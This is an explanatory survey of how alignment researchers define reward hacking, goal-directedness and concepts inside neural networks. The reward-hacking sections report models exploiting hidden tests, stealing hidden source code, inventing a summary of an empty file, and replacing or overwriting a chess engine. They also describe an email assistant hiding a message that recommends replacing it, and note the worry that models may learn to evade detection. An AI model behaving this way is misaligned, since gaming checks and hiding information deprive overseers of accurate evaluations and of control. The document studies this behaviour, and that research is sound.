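Researchers who study reward hacking rarely have to invent awkward cases, because AI systems keep producing them. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the measure people use to train or test it but fails at the harder-to-measure goal that the measure stands in for. Researchers call such a measure a proxy.

The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number calculated by a rule called the reward function. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell a famous case from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI used the score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, as the reward. Players understand that the goal is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon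 where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

More recent cases involve AI models that can write and run computer code.

- *The hidden tests.* METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests that METR had hidden. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.
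- *The missing article.* Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the company Anthropic, an empty file in place of an article to summarize. The model read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary.
- *The chess game.* Researchers at Palisade told several models to beat a powerful chess program. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the program with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position.

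### From collected stories to experiments

For years, researchers mostly shared such examples as anecdotes. Victoria Krakovna published a list in 2018, and in 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases from evolutionary computing. Dharna and colleagues add 26 surprising results of several kinds, including 16 new firsthand accounts.

The cases come from very different kinds of algorithm. In one, people watched video clips to judge whether a robot claw had grasped an object, and the system learned to hold the claw between the object and the camera. A second system had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. It hid details of the photographs in the maps, in a pattern almost invisible to people, and used them to rebuild the photographs. A third system, which was rewarded for finding new screens in *Pokémon Red*, stayed near animated flowers and water because they kept producing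 new images.

A collection like this proves that reward hacking happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody collects the runs in which nothing surprising happened. Lists of repeated discoveries have the same limitation. The cause of a single case can also be uncertain. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever on a course without a lagoon. That is plausible, but testing it would require changing the course and training the system again.

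Experimenters can make such changes on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, three with coding tasks and five without, in which a model can score highly in a way its developers or users did not intend. In one setting, the model is an email assistant that decides which emails the user should read. A colleague emails the user to recommend replacing the assistant with a better one. In the control version, the colleague recommends replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a messaging service. If a model hid the first email 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time, its rate of gaming would be the difference, 20 percentage points. Without the control, researchers could not tell whether a model that hid the first email was serving itself or tended to ignore such messages in general.

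All the leading models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To look for causes, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by using reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning.

| What changed | Effect on the rate of gaming |
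|---|---|
| Reasoning training, four pairs of models | rose by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair |
| The same training, coding settings only | rose by 301% on average |
| The same training, other settings only | rose by 43% on average |
| High instead of low reasoning effort, six models | rose in all six, but the error bars overlap for three |
| Letting the model give up, or forbidding particular exploits | fell substantially, but not to zero |

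Some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat until they had the extra training, so part of the increase in cheating may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. Researchers can now investigate this with further experiments, which they could not do with a list of anecdotes.

Experimenters can also design tasks so that passing the tests shows that a model took a shortcut. In two of the coding settings, one test requires a wrong answer, so a model that passes every test can't have solved the problem as stated. Similarly, the tests in ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks from 2025 that *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes and reuses, contradict the written instructions, so any model that passes must have taken a shortcut.

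### Four mechanisms and the definition of 2022

Long before these experiments, people had noticed that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it.

1. *Regressional.* A high score is partly luck, so choosing the highest scorer also selects for luck.
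2. *Extremal.* A proxy that follows the goal over the ordinary range may stop doing so at extreme values.
3. *Causal.* The proxy and the goal may go together although the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Holding a flame to a thermometer raises the reading but doesn't warm the room.
4. *Adversarial.* Someone with other aims may learn what the proxy is and exploit it.

These categories help explain why a proxy failed, but they don't define failure. Later work has made parts of the explanation exact. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how selecting for ever higher proxy scores can stop improving the outcome, or even make it worse, if the proxy's errors are sometimes extremely large compared with the variation in the goal.

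Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they called the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

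Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, which is the true reward, but may tell the robot about only some of the rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that counts the attic only | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The proxy that counts two rooms scores these options equally, and a tie doesn't count as a reversal. No other choice of rooms to clean produces a reversal either, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms.

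That proxy stops being unhackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose that under one policy the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random half of days. Its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, its average proxy reward rises to 0.6 but its average true reward falls to 0.6.

The robot can make this kind of exchange because average reward depends linearly on how often it does each thing. Cleaning the attic slightly more raises the proxy, and cutting kitchen cleaning by a larger amount more than cancels the benefit to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar is possible in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every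 policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it rates all policies equally. A proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore unhackable only if it is trivial, in which case the system can't learn anything from it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

According to one theorem, if there are finitely many policies, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem needs one more condition to exclude an unusual case. It also develops a broader theory that covers systems that plan with inaccurate predictions of their surroundings, and derives the theorem about random policies as a special case. Other researchers can correct and generalize the 2022 definition in this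 way because it is exact, and their use of it is a modest sign of fruitfulness in Carnap's sense.

The definition matches the informal notion less well. A dishwashing robot could in theory have a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Because that policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, it is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, but the robot would almost certainly never find it. Skalse and colleagues themselves called the definition "arguably too strict". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't infer from a pair's hackability whether the policy a system learns will be good or bad.

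### Newer definitions and the cases they miss

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tried to define reward hacking in a way that was closer to what people mean by the term. They argued that it requires a proxy that once looked reasonable. A system that maximizes the negative of the true reward does badly, for example, but nobody would say that it had hacked a proxy. They also wanted a threshold for how badly the system must do, because a mediocre result is not necessarily a hack.

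They met both requirements with a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In a traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the ramps onto the highway, so traffic already on it moved fast while everyone behind them waited. The measure of total commuting time was about 25 times worse than with human-like driving. The definition also fitted the other four environments, which included controlling a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated patients.

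This definition still leaves out some cases that worry people who test AI models. If a task is too hard for the base policy, that policy earns no true reward. A model that fakes a solution earns none either, so it does no worse than the base policy and doesn't count as hacking unless the true reward penalizes cheating.

More recent studies mostly use definitions that suit a particular test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding models 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, and kept hidden other tests that combine the features. It measures hacking by how much the pass rate drops from the visible tests to the hidden ones. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

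| Definition | What it applies to | Example it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | two reward functions | the boat's score and finishing the race | whether a particular system has hacked anything |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | a policy compared with a base policy | the cars that block ramps | faked solutions to tasks the base policy would fail |
| Zhao and colleagues | pass rates on two sets of tests | code that works only on the visible tests | a stolen solution that is correct |
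| METR | a model's behaviour during a test | extracting hidden source code | arguably the boat, which used no bug and broke no stated rule |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | a single action | the invented summary | how to decide what people intended |

Zhao and colleagues' measure can also count ordinary mistakes as reward hacking. They found larger drops for smaller models, but a weak programmer who honestly tries to build every feature may also write parts that work separately but fail together.

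Stolen solutions raise the question of whether a correct answer can be a hack. Two papers treat the method as part of the goal, even if nobody checked it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a correct answer as a hack if the model used a leaked answer, because the true reward also requires a sound and complete process. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also counts it as a hack when a model satisfies an automatic checker without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

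Some of the disagreement comes from using one term for two things. *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that developers did not want to reward, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task that somebody has described to it. A model that overuses the word "genuinely" because its training rewarded the word is exploiting a reward but not cheating on a task. Another model can learn to cheat on tasks from reading documents about reward hacking, without ever receiving a reward for cheating. Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions fit the first model better, and METR's fits the second.

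### When the count depends on cheating

METR has a practical reason to care about what counts as reward hacking, because it measures models' abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

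| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

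METR has a practical need for formalization, as telephone engineers did in the 1920s, because its estimate depends on how cheating is handled. But a perfect definition of cheating would meet only part of that need. METR already has a working definition, and the three estimates start from the same detected attempts. Counting an attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success can overestimate one that could not. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also needs to know what the model would have done if it had not cheated, which no definition can determine.

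### Whether the notion is ripe

Reward hacking has many examples, a suitable mathematical theory and strong demand for a formal definition. Actual causation had all three in 2001, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a definition. Reward hacking has an advantage over actual causation because researchers can run experiments to produce new cases, including some where it is clear from the start whether the behavior counts as reward hacking. There is also some agreement on a formal starting point, since *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse's definition "canonical", though also "particularly strict".

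Separate lines of theory have also reached similar conclusions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) starts from the economics of employers who can measure only part of a worker's job. It concludes, as Skalse's theorem suggests, that designers should not expect to eliminate reward hacking entirely. This shared conclusion does not make their definitions of reward hacking equivalent.

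The number of examples overstates the evidence, because many of the models are alike. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading coding model it tested tried to hack the reward, but developers train such models in similar ways and sometimes on one another's outputs. For example, one of the OLMo models in Nishimura-Gasparian's study was trained on text written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which the study also includes. Different studies also use some of the same models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models to test the effect of reinforcement learning, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, was also used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Ten models that look for hidden tests may be closer to one independent example than to ten. The boat, the hidden detail in the maps and the flowers in *Pokémon Red* are fewer but more independent, since different teams built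 those systems and trained them on different measures.

The examples may also become less representative. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking had declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Newer models may simply cheat less, but METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to avoid detection, in which case researchers would be left with the cases that are easiest to notice.

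More examples would not settle what reward hacking means unless they distinguished between rival definitions, as Cantor's and Peano's examples did for dimension. The stolen but correct solution and the faked solution to an impossible task both do this, but they mostly reveal a disagreement about what people intended, which may be the part that is hard to define.

Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions both take the true reward as given. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* notes that it is often unavailable in practice. When Laidlaw and colleagues studied a language model, they had to use a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train the language model directly on the large reward model, because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw said of reward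 hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it".

People may not always recognize reward hacking when they see it. *EvilGenie* tested three companies' coding agents on 145 clear problems and nine ambiguous ones, and found far more hacking on the ambiguous ones. The comparison is rough because there were so few ambiguous problems. Unclear instructions may also encourage models to cheat, or may just make it harder to tell cheating from a reasonable reading of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that ordinary instructions don't list everything a model may or may not do, so some of this ambiguity may be unavoidable.

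One way around the difficulty is to leave intention out of the mathematics. Kolmogorov's axioms don't determine which probabilities are right for Bertrand's chords, and Shannon's theory leaves out what messages mean. Researchers could similarly agree on a definition of hacking a proxy relative to a given true reward. It would be good enough for proving theorems and designing safer training methods, but METR would still have to decide what each task was meant to allow before applying the definition to a model's work.

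## Goal-directedness: rival definitions compared

Several arguments about AI risk assume that a system pursues goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives two of the usual reasons for concern. A system that competently pursues a goal may pursue it harmfully in situations its designers did not anticipate. It may also try to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, because both help with many goals. Anyone who uses these arguments needs to know which systems they apply to.

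The phrase "pursues a goal" fits some familiar systems better than others. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, but only by switching a heater on and off. A chess program finds a new route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the old one, but does nothing beyond the board. A language model takes on almost any task a user describes, but sometimes does it carelessly.

Researchers agree more about the loose idea of an agent than about an exact definition. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls definitions of an agent "not particularly controversial" at the conceptual level. But *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 complaint that no definition was universally accepted.

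### Three definitions that start from Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. Three formal definitions develop his idea in different ways.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of description fits a system better. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to reach it. A device description fits a falling stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The two descriptions are about equally simple for a thermostat. A device description of the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of numbers, while the agent description,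 "it wants to win at Go", is short.

Orseau and his co-authors tested this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the object went straight to one balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles, the device description did better by a factor of more than 200 million. On a third path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description with a single fixed goal fitted this path worse than a device description, but an agent description that allowed occasional changes of goal fitted it much better than either. Whether the object was better described as an agent therefore depended on which goals the observer considered.

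MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of choosing between two descriptions. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. They then predict that the system will choose each action with a probability proportional to

*e*^(β × expected utility of the action).

If β is zero, the rule predicts random choices, and as β grows, it gives the best action a higher probability. Among all rules that reach a given average utility, this one keeps the choices as random as possible, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score measures how much better the best such rule predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

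For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best rule also gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability the rule assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

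Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different one if its customers became more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

By this test a thermostat isn't an agent either. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished system isn't, because it no longer learns.

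### Two mice on one grid

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese has a 90% chance of being in the right-hand square and is otherwise in the left-hand one, and the mouse must choose a direction without seeing the cheese. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. Turning right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and turning left with a probability of 30%. After enough trials, a live mouse learns to turn right.

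Suppose a clockwork mouse that can only turn right takes the same test. The table compares the two mice on this grid and on a changed grid where the cheese is on the left 90% of the time.

| Test | Live mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheese, original grid | 70% | 70% |
| MEG, original grid | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Chance of cheese, changed grid, after learning | 70% | 30% |
| Kenton and colleagues' definition | an agent | not an agent |
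| MEG over both grids together | 0.69 | 0 |

On the original grid, both mice always make the best choice, so assuming that they want cheese predicts their behaviour perfectly, and both get the highest possible score. Only the live mouse changes direction when the cheese moves, which is what Kenton and colleagues' definition requires.

In the last row, each grid comes up half the time and the live mouse can tell which grid it is on. Knowing that a mouse wants cheese then doesn't help predict the clockwork mouse, which makes the better choice on one grid and the worse choice on the other. The two definitions now agree. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their measure to cover changes like this but leave the work for later.

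None of these papers proves that any two of the three definitions are equivalent. MEG and Kenton and colleagues' definition are not equivalent as they stand, because the clockwork mouse gets the top score on MEG but fails Kenton and colleagues' definition. Orseau's definition is of little use for judging either mouse because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a single choice between two actions is already so simple that describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter.

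The other two definitions also depend on how someone sets up the model. Kenton and colleagues' method needs a model that separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones affect each other. MacDermott and colleagues show that people can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only when they are included. MEG avoids this problem but depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. If the function covers the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at producing the text it produces would therefore tell us little.

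### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition can avoid choices of this kind. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking any of these four conditions.

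- *Boundary.* When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.
- *Source of action.* Whether an action starts inside the system can depend on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- *Goal.* Some goal fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for excluding such empty goals.
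- *Adaptation.* A mouse that follows a fixed rule may turn left when it sees cheese on the left and right when it sees cheese on the right. Its actions adapt to what it sees, but its rule never changes.

This is a good reason to state the choices openly, but it doesn't show that an exact definition is impossible. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. The description length of a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame mathematically or formally prove their claim, so nobody can yet say how much a verdict changes between frames.

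The choice of frame can matter a great deal in Orseau's definition. The most general version halves a description's weight for every extra bit in its length. A device description can then include a program that works out the best actions for any goal, so an agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program, however long we watch the system. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to run, which weakens this limit but gives the observer another choice.

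### What competent behaviour reveals

Another approach is to ask what a system must have learned to succeed in many different situations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that keeps choosing well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the system's choices.

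In a simple version with the mouse, the cheese is always on the right and the mouse slips a quarter of the time, but an observer doesn't know how often it slips. The observer sometimes replaces this grid with one that has no ice and has cheese on the left. The mouse knows how often this happens but not which grid it is on. If the icy grid comes up with probability *r*, turning right wins the cheese with probability 0.75*r*, and turning left wins it with probability 0.25*r* + (1 − *r*). These are equal when *r* = 2/3, so a mouse that always makes the best choice switches from left to right as *r* rises past 2/3. An observer who sees where the switch happens can calculate that the mouse slips 25% of the time.

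The observer must already know that the mouse wants cheese, and Richens and Everitt's procedure likewise takes the utility function as given. The theorem therefore links competence to knowledge of the world but doesn't define a goal. Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that this inference is strictly limited when the system's model of the world is wrong. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may not want it, or may be mistaken about where it is.

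### Measurements on language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, have a false picture of the situation, or not be pursuing the goal very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

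For example, if random choices produce a 15 cm tower and a model capable of building a 17 cm tower builds one of 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75. A model's full ability was estimated by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks.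 Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still did not perform to its full ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The ranking was also similar for how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling and for how many measurements it took when measuring was its only task. The exceptions were the Gemini models on the falling tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the number of measurements.

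This is some evidence that the tests measure a lasting property of a model. But every test involved blocks and measured persistence or effort. Everitt and colleagues did not rank the models by MEG or by Kenton and colleagues' definition, so their results don't show whether the rival definitions would agree. They also tested the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. A low score may mean that a model is pursuing something else, such as the short answers its developers trained it to give.

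Arghal and colleagues studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect how well it did. It also reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% without the key.

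Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, to find out whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

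The experiment offers suggestive but not strong evidence that the model uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves. Often two of the four possible moves are equally good, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%), and changing the model's internal activity did not reliably change its moves.

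### Whether "goal" names one thing

Some alignment researchers suspect that people who worry about goal-directed AI without being able to say what it is may be starting from the word "goal" instead of a real property. AI researchers have long given parts of their programs names like "understand" or "goal", which make a program sound as if it already does what they hope it will do. An old remedy is to give the part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it does the job. The same worry applies to "reward", which sounds like something a system wants, although in training it is a number that determines how the system changes.

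Each definition passes this test on its own. We could call MEG "predictability from a utility function", Kenton and colleagues' property "adaptation to changed consequences" and Everitt and colleagues' score "use of available ability", and still calculate or test for all three. But without the shared word, we would have much less reason to assume that they are the same property, and the clockwork mouse shows that something can have one of the first two without the other.

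Different arguments about risk may depend on different properties. The concern that a system will avoid shutdown is mostly about adaptation, that is, whether the system would find another way to its goal if someone blocked the first. We can't tell this from a high MEG score on ordinary behaviour, since the clockwork mouse gets one too. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long task may care more about Everitt and colleagues' score.

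The definitions show some signs of converging. MacDermott and colleagues correct a fault in Kenton and colleagues' method, and their proposed extension would bring the two closer. But the definitions were not developed independently. All three start from Dennett, Tom Everitt co-wrote the 2022 and 2024 papers and worked on the 2025 experiments, and MacDermott also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The rival accounts of randomness converged when theorems showed that they picked out the same sequences. For goal-directedness, the best evidence so far is that the definitions agree on small examples, and only after somebody has chosen which changes to test.

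## Concepts inside neural networks: new mathematical tools and a uniqueness result

If a system's behaviour doesn't reveal what it is pursuing, an observer could look inside it. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to identify which patterns in them correspond to concepts such as "tennis" or "refusal". Some alignment plans depend on doing this reliably. For example, developers might look for a network's internal representation of honesty and check whether it is active when the network answers a question. They would first need to know what counts as a concept and what counts as finding one.

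Researchers usually call these patterns features, but they use the word in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in activation space, and parts of circuits among the word's meanings, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out another ambiguity, since "feature" can mean either the pattern that carries information or what that information is about.

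*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a working definition of a feature as a geometric structure among a network's activations that helps predict whether a concept is present and has a causal effect on whether the network expresses it. The definition deliberately leaves open the structure's mathematical form, so it lacks what Carnap called exactness. Theorists of deep learning have an exact definition of feature learning, which concerns how the effects of small parameter changes on different inputs are related and how that relation shifts during training. But *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that this definition offers little help with interpretation. In Carnap's terms, the definition lacks similarity to the informal concept.

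### Definitions that hold up under pressure

John Wentworth thinks a good definition should be what he calls a true name, a mathematical formulation of an idea that keeps working when someone optimizes hard against it. His example is an engineer who wants a device's radio emissions to reveal nothing about its internal signals. Requiring zero correlation between the two is not enough. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the emission is its square. The correlation is zero, but the emission reveals whether the signal is 0, which is 0.918 bits of information. Requiring zero mutual information, meaning that the emission does not reduce uncertainty about the signal, as Shannon measured it, rules out such leaks however clever the eavesdropper is.

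Critics replied that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two unrelated coins might look connected because both happened to land heads, heads, tails. Wentworth answered that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is always within 0.01 of the true value, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 0.02 compared with the best option.

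Another objection is harder to answer. Suppose the device's electricity use is randomly 0 or 1, and it emits a 1 exactly when its electricity use differs from a secret digit. Neither the emission nor the electricity use alone reveals anything about the digit, but together they determine it. The engineer has applied mutual information to too few variables, but its definition is fine.

Scott Garrabrant mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought that surviving optimization was a consequence of being a true name, not the definition of one. He compared it to describing inertia as resistance to being pushed, which is true but not an exact definition. Wentworth accepted the point. Surviving optimization, like an equivalence result, comes too late to be a sign of ripeness.

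### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions while explaining them with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one person's concepts are guaranteed to translate into the other's. They represent a concept as a latent, an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows the latent, the parts of the system are independent, so one part gives no further information about another.
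- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

Suppose someone secretly chooses red or black, then draws a random card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the cards are independent once it is known. The suit of the first card meets the mediation condition but not redundancy, since the second card doesn't reveal it.

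The colour is also the only natural latent here, apart from changes of label. If another variable left the colour uncertain, we could still infer from a red first card that the second is red, so that variable would not make the cards independent. Every variable that meets the mediation condition must therefore determine the colour. If such a variable is also a natural latent, the same argument in reverse shows that the colour determines it.

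The theorem about translation concerns two people, Alice and Bob, and assumes that:

- they make the same predictions about the observations;
- they divide the observations into the same parts;
- each of them uses a latent that meets the mediation condition.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses only if hers is natural. Bob could use either card as his latent, so Alice must be able to work hers out from either card alone. Redundancy therefore follows from requiring guaranteed translation. As with Shannon's theorem, someone who doesn't require this need not accept the conclusion.

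Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version for cases that meet the conditions only approximately. In their example, Carol has a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains, which averages 0.058 bits. Most of it comes from coins that are almost fair, because 1,000 flips locate the bias only to within about 0.03. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so it guarantees that the bias determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

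Neither variable in this example is an exact natural latent. By a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The winning side carries at most 1 bit, so it leaves at least 2.9 bits unexplained. The exact bias explains all of the roughly 3.9 bits, but no finite batch can reveal it exactly. Rounding the bias is a compromise, since a coarser value is easier to recover but explains less.

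### A proof that failed and came back

Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser definition, which requires only that somebody who knows one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The colour of the cards combined with an unrelated coin toss still meets this definition. Two latents that meet it can contain different noise, so they need not determine each other. The looser definition is easier to check in data, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one does too.

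In 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most about nine times as large, but they later marked one step as invalid. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the mistake and proves a related result using a different measure of error.

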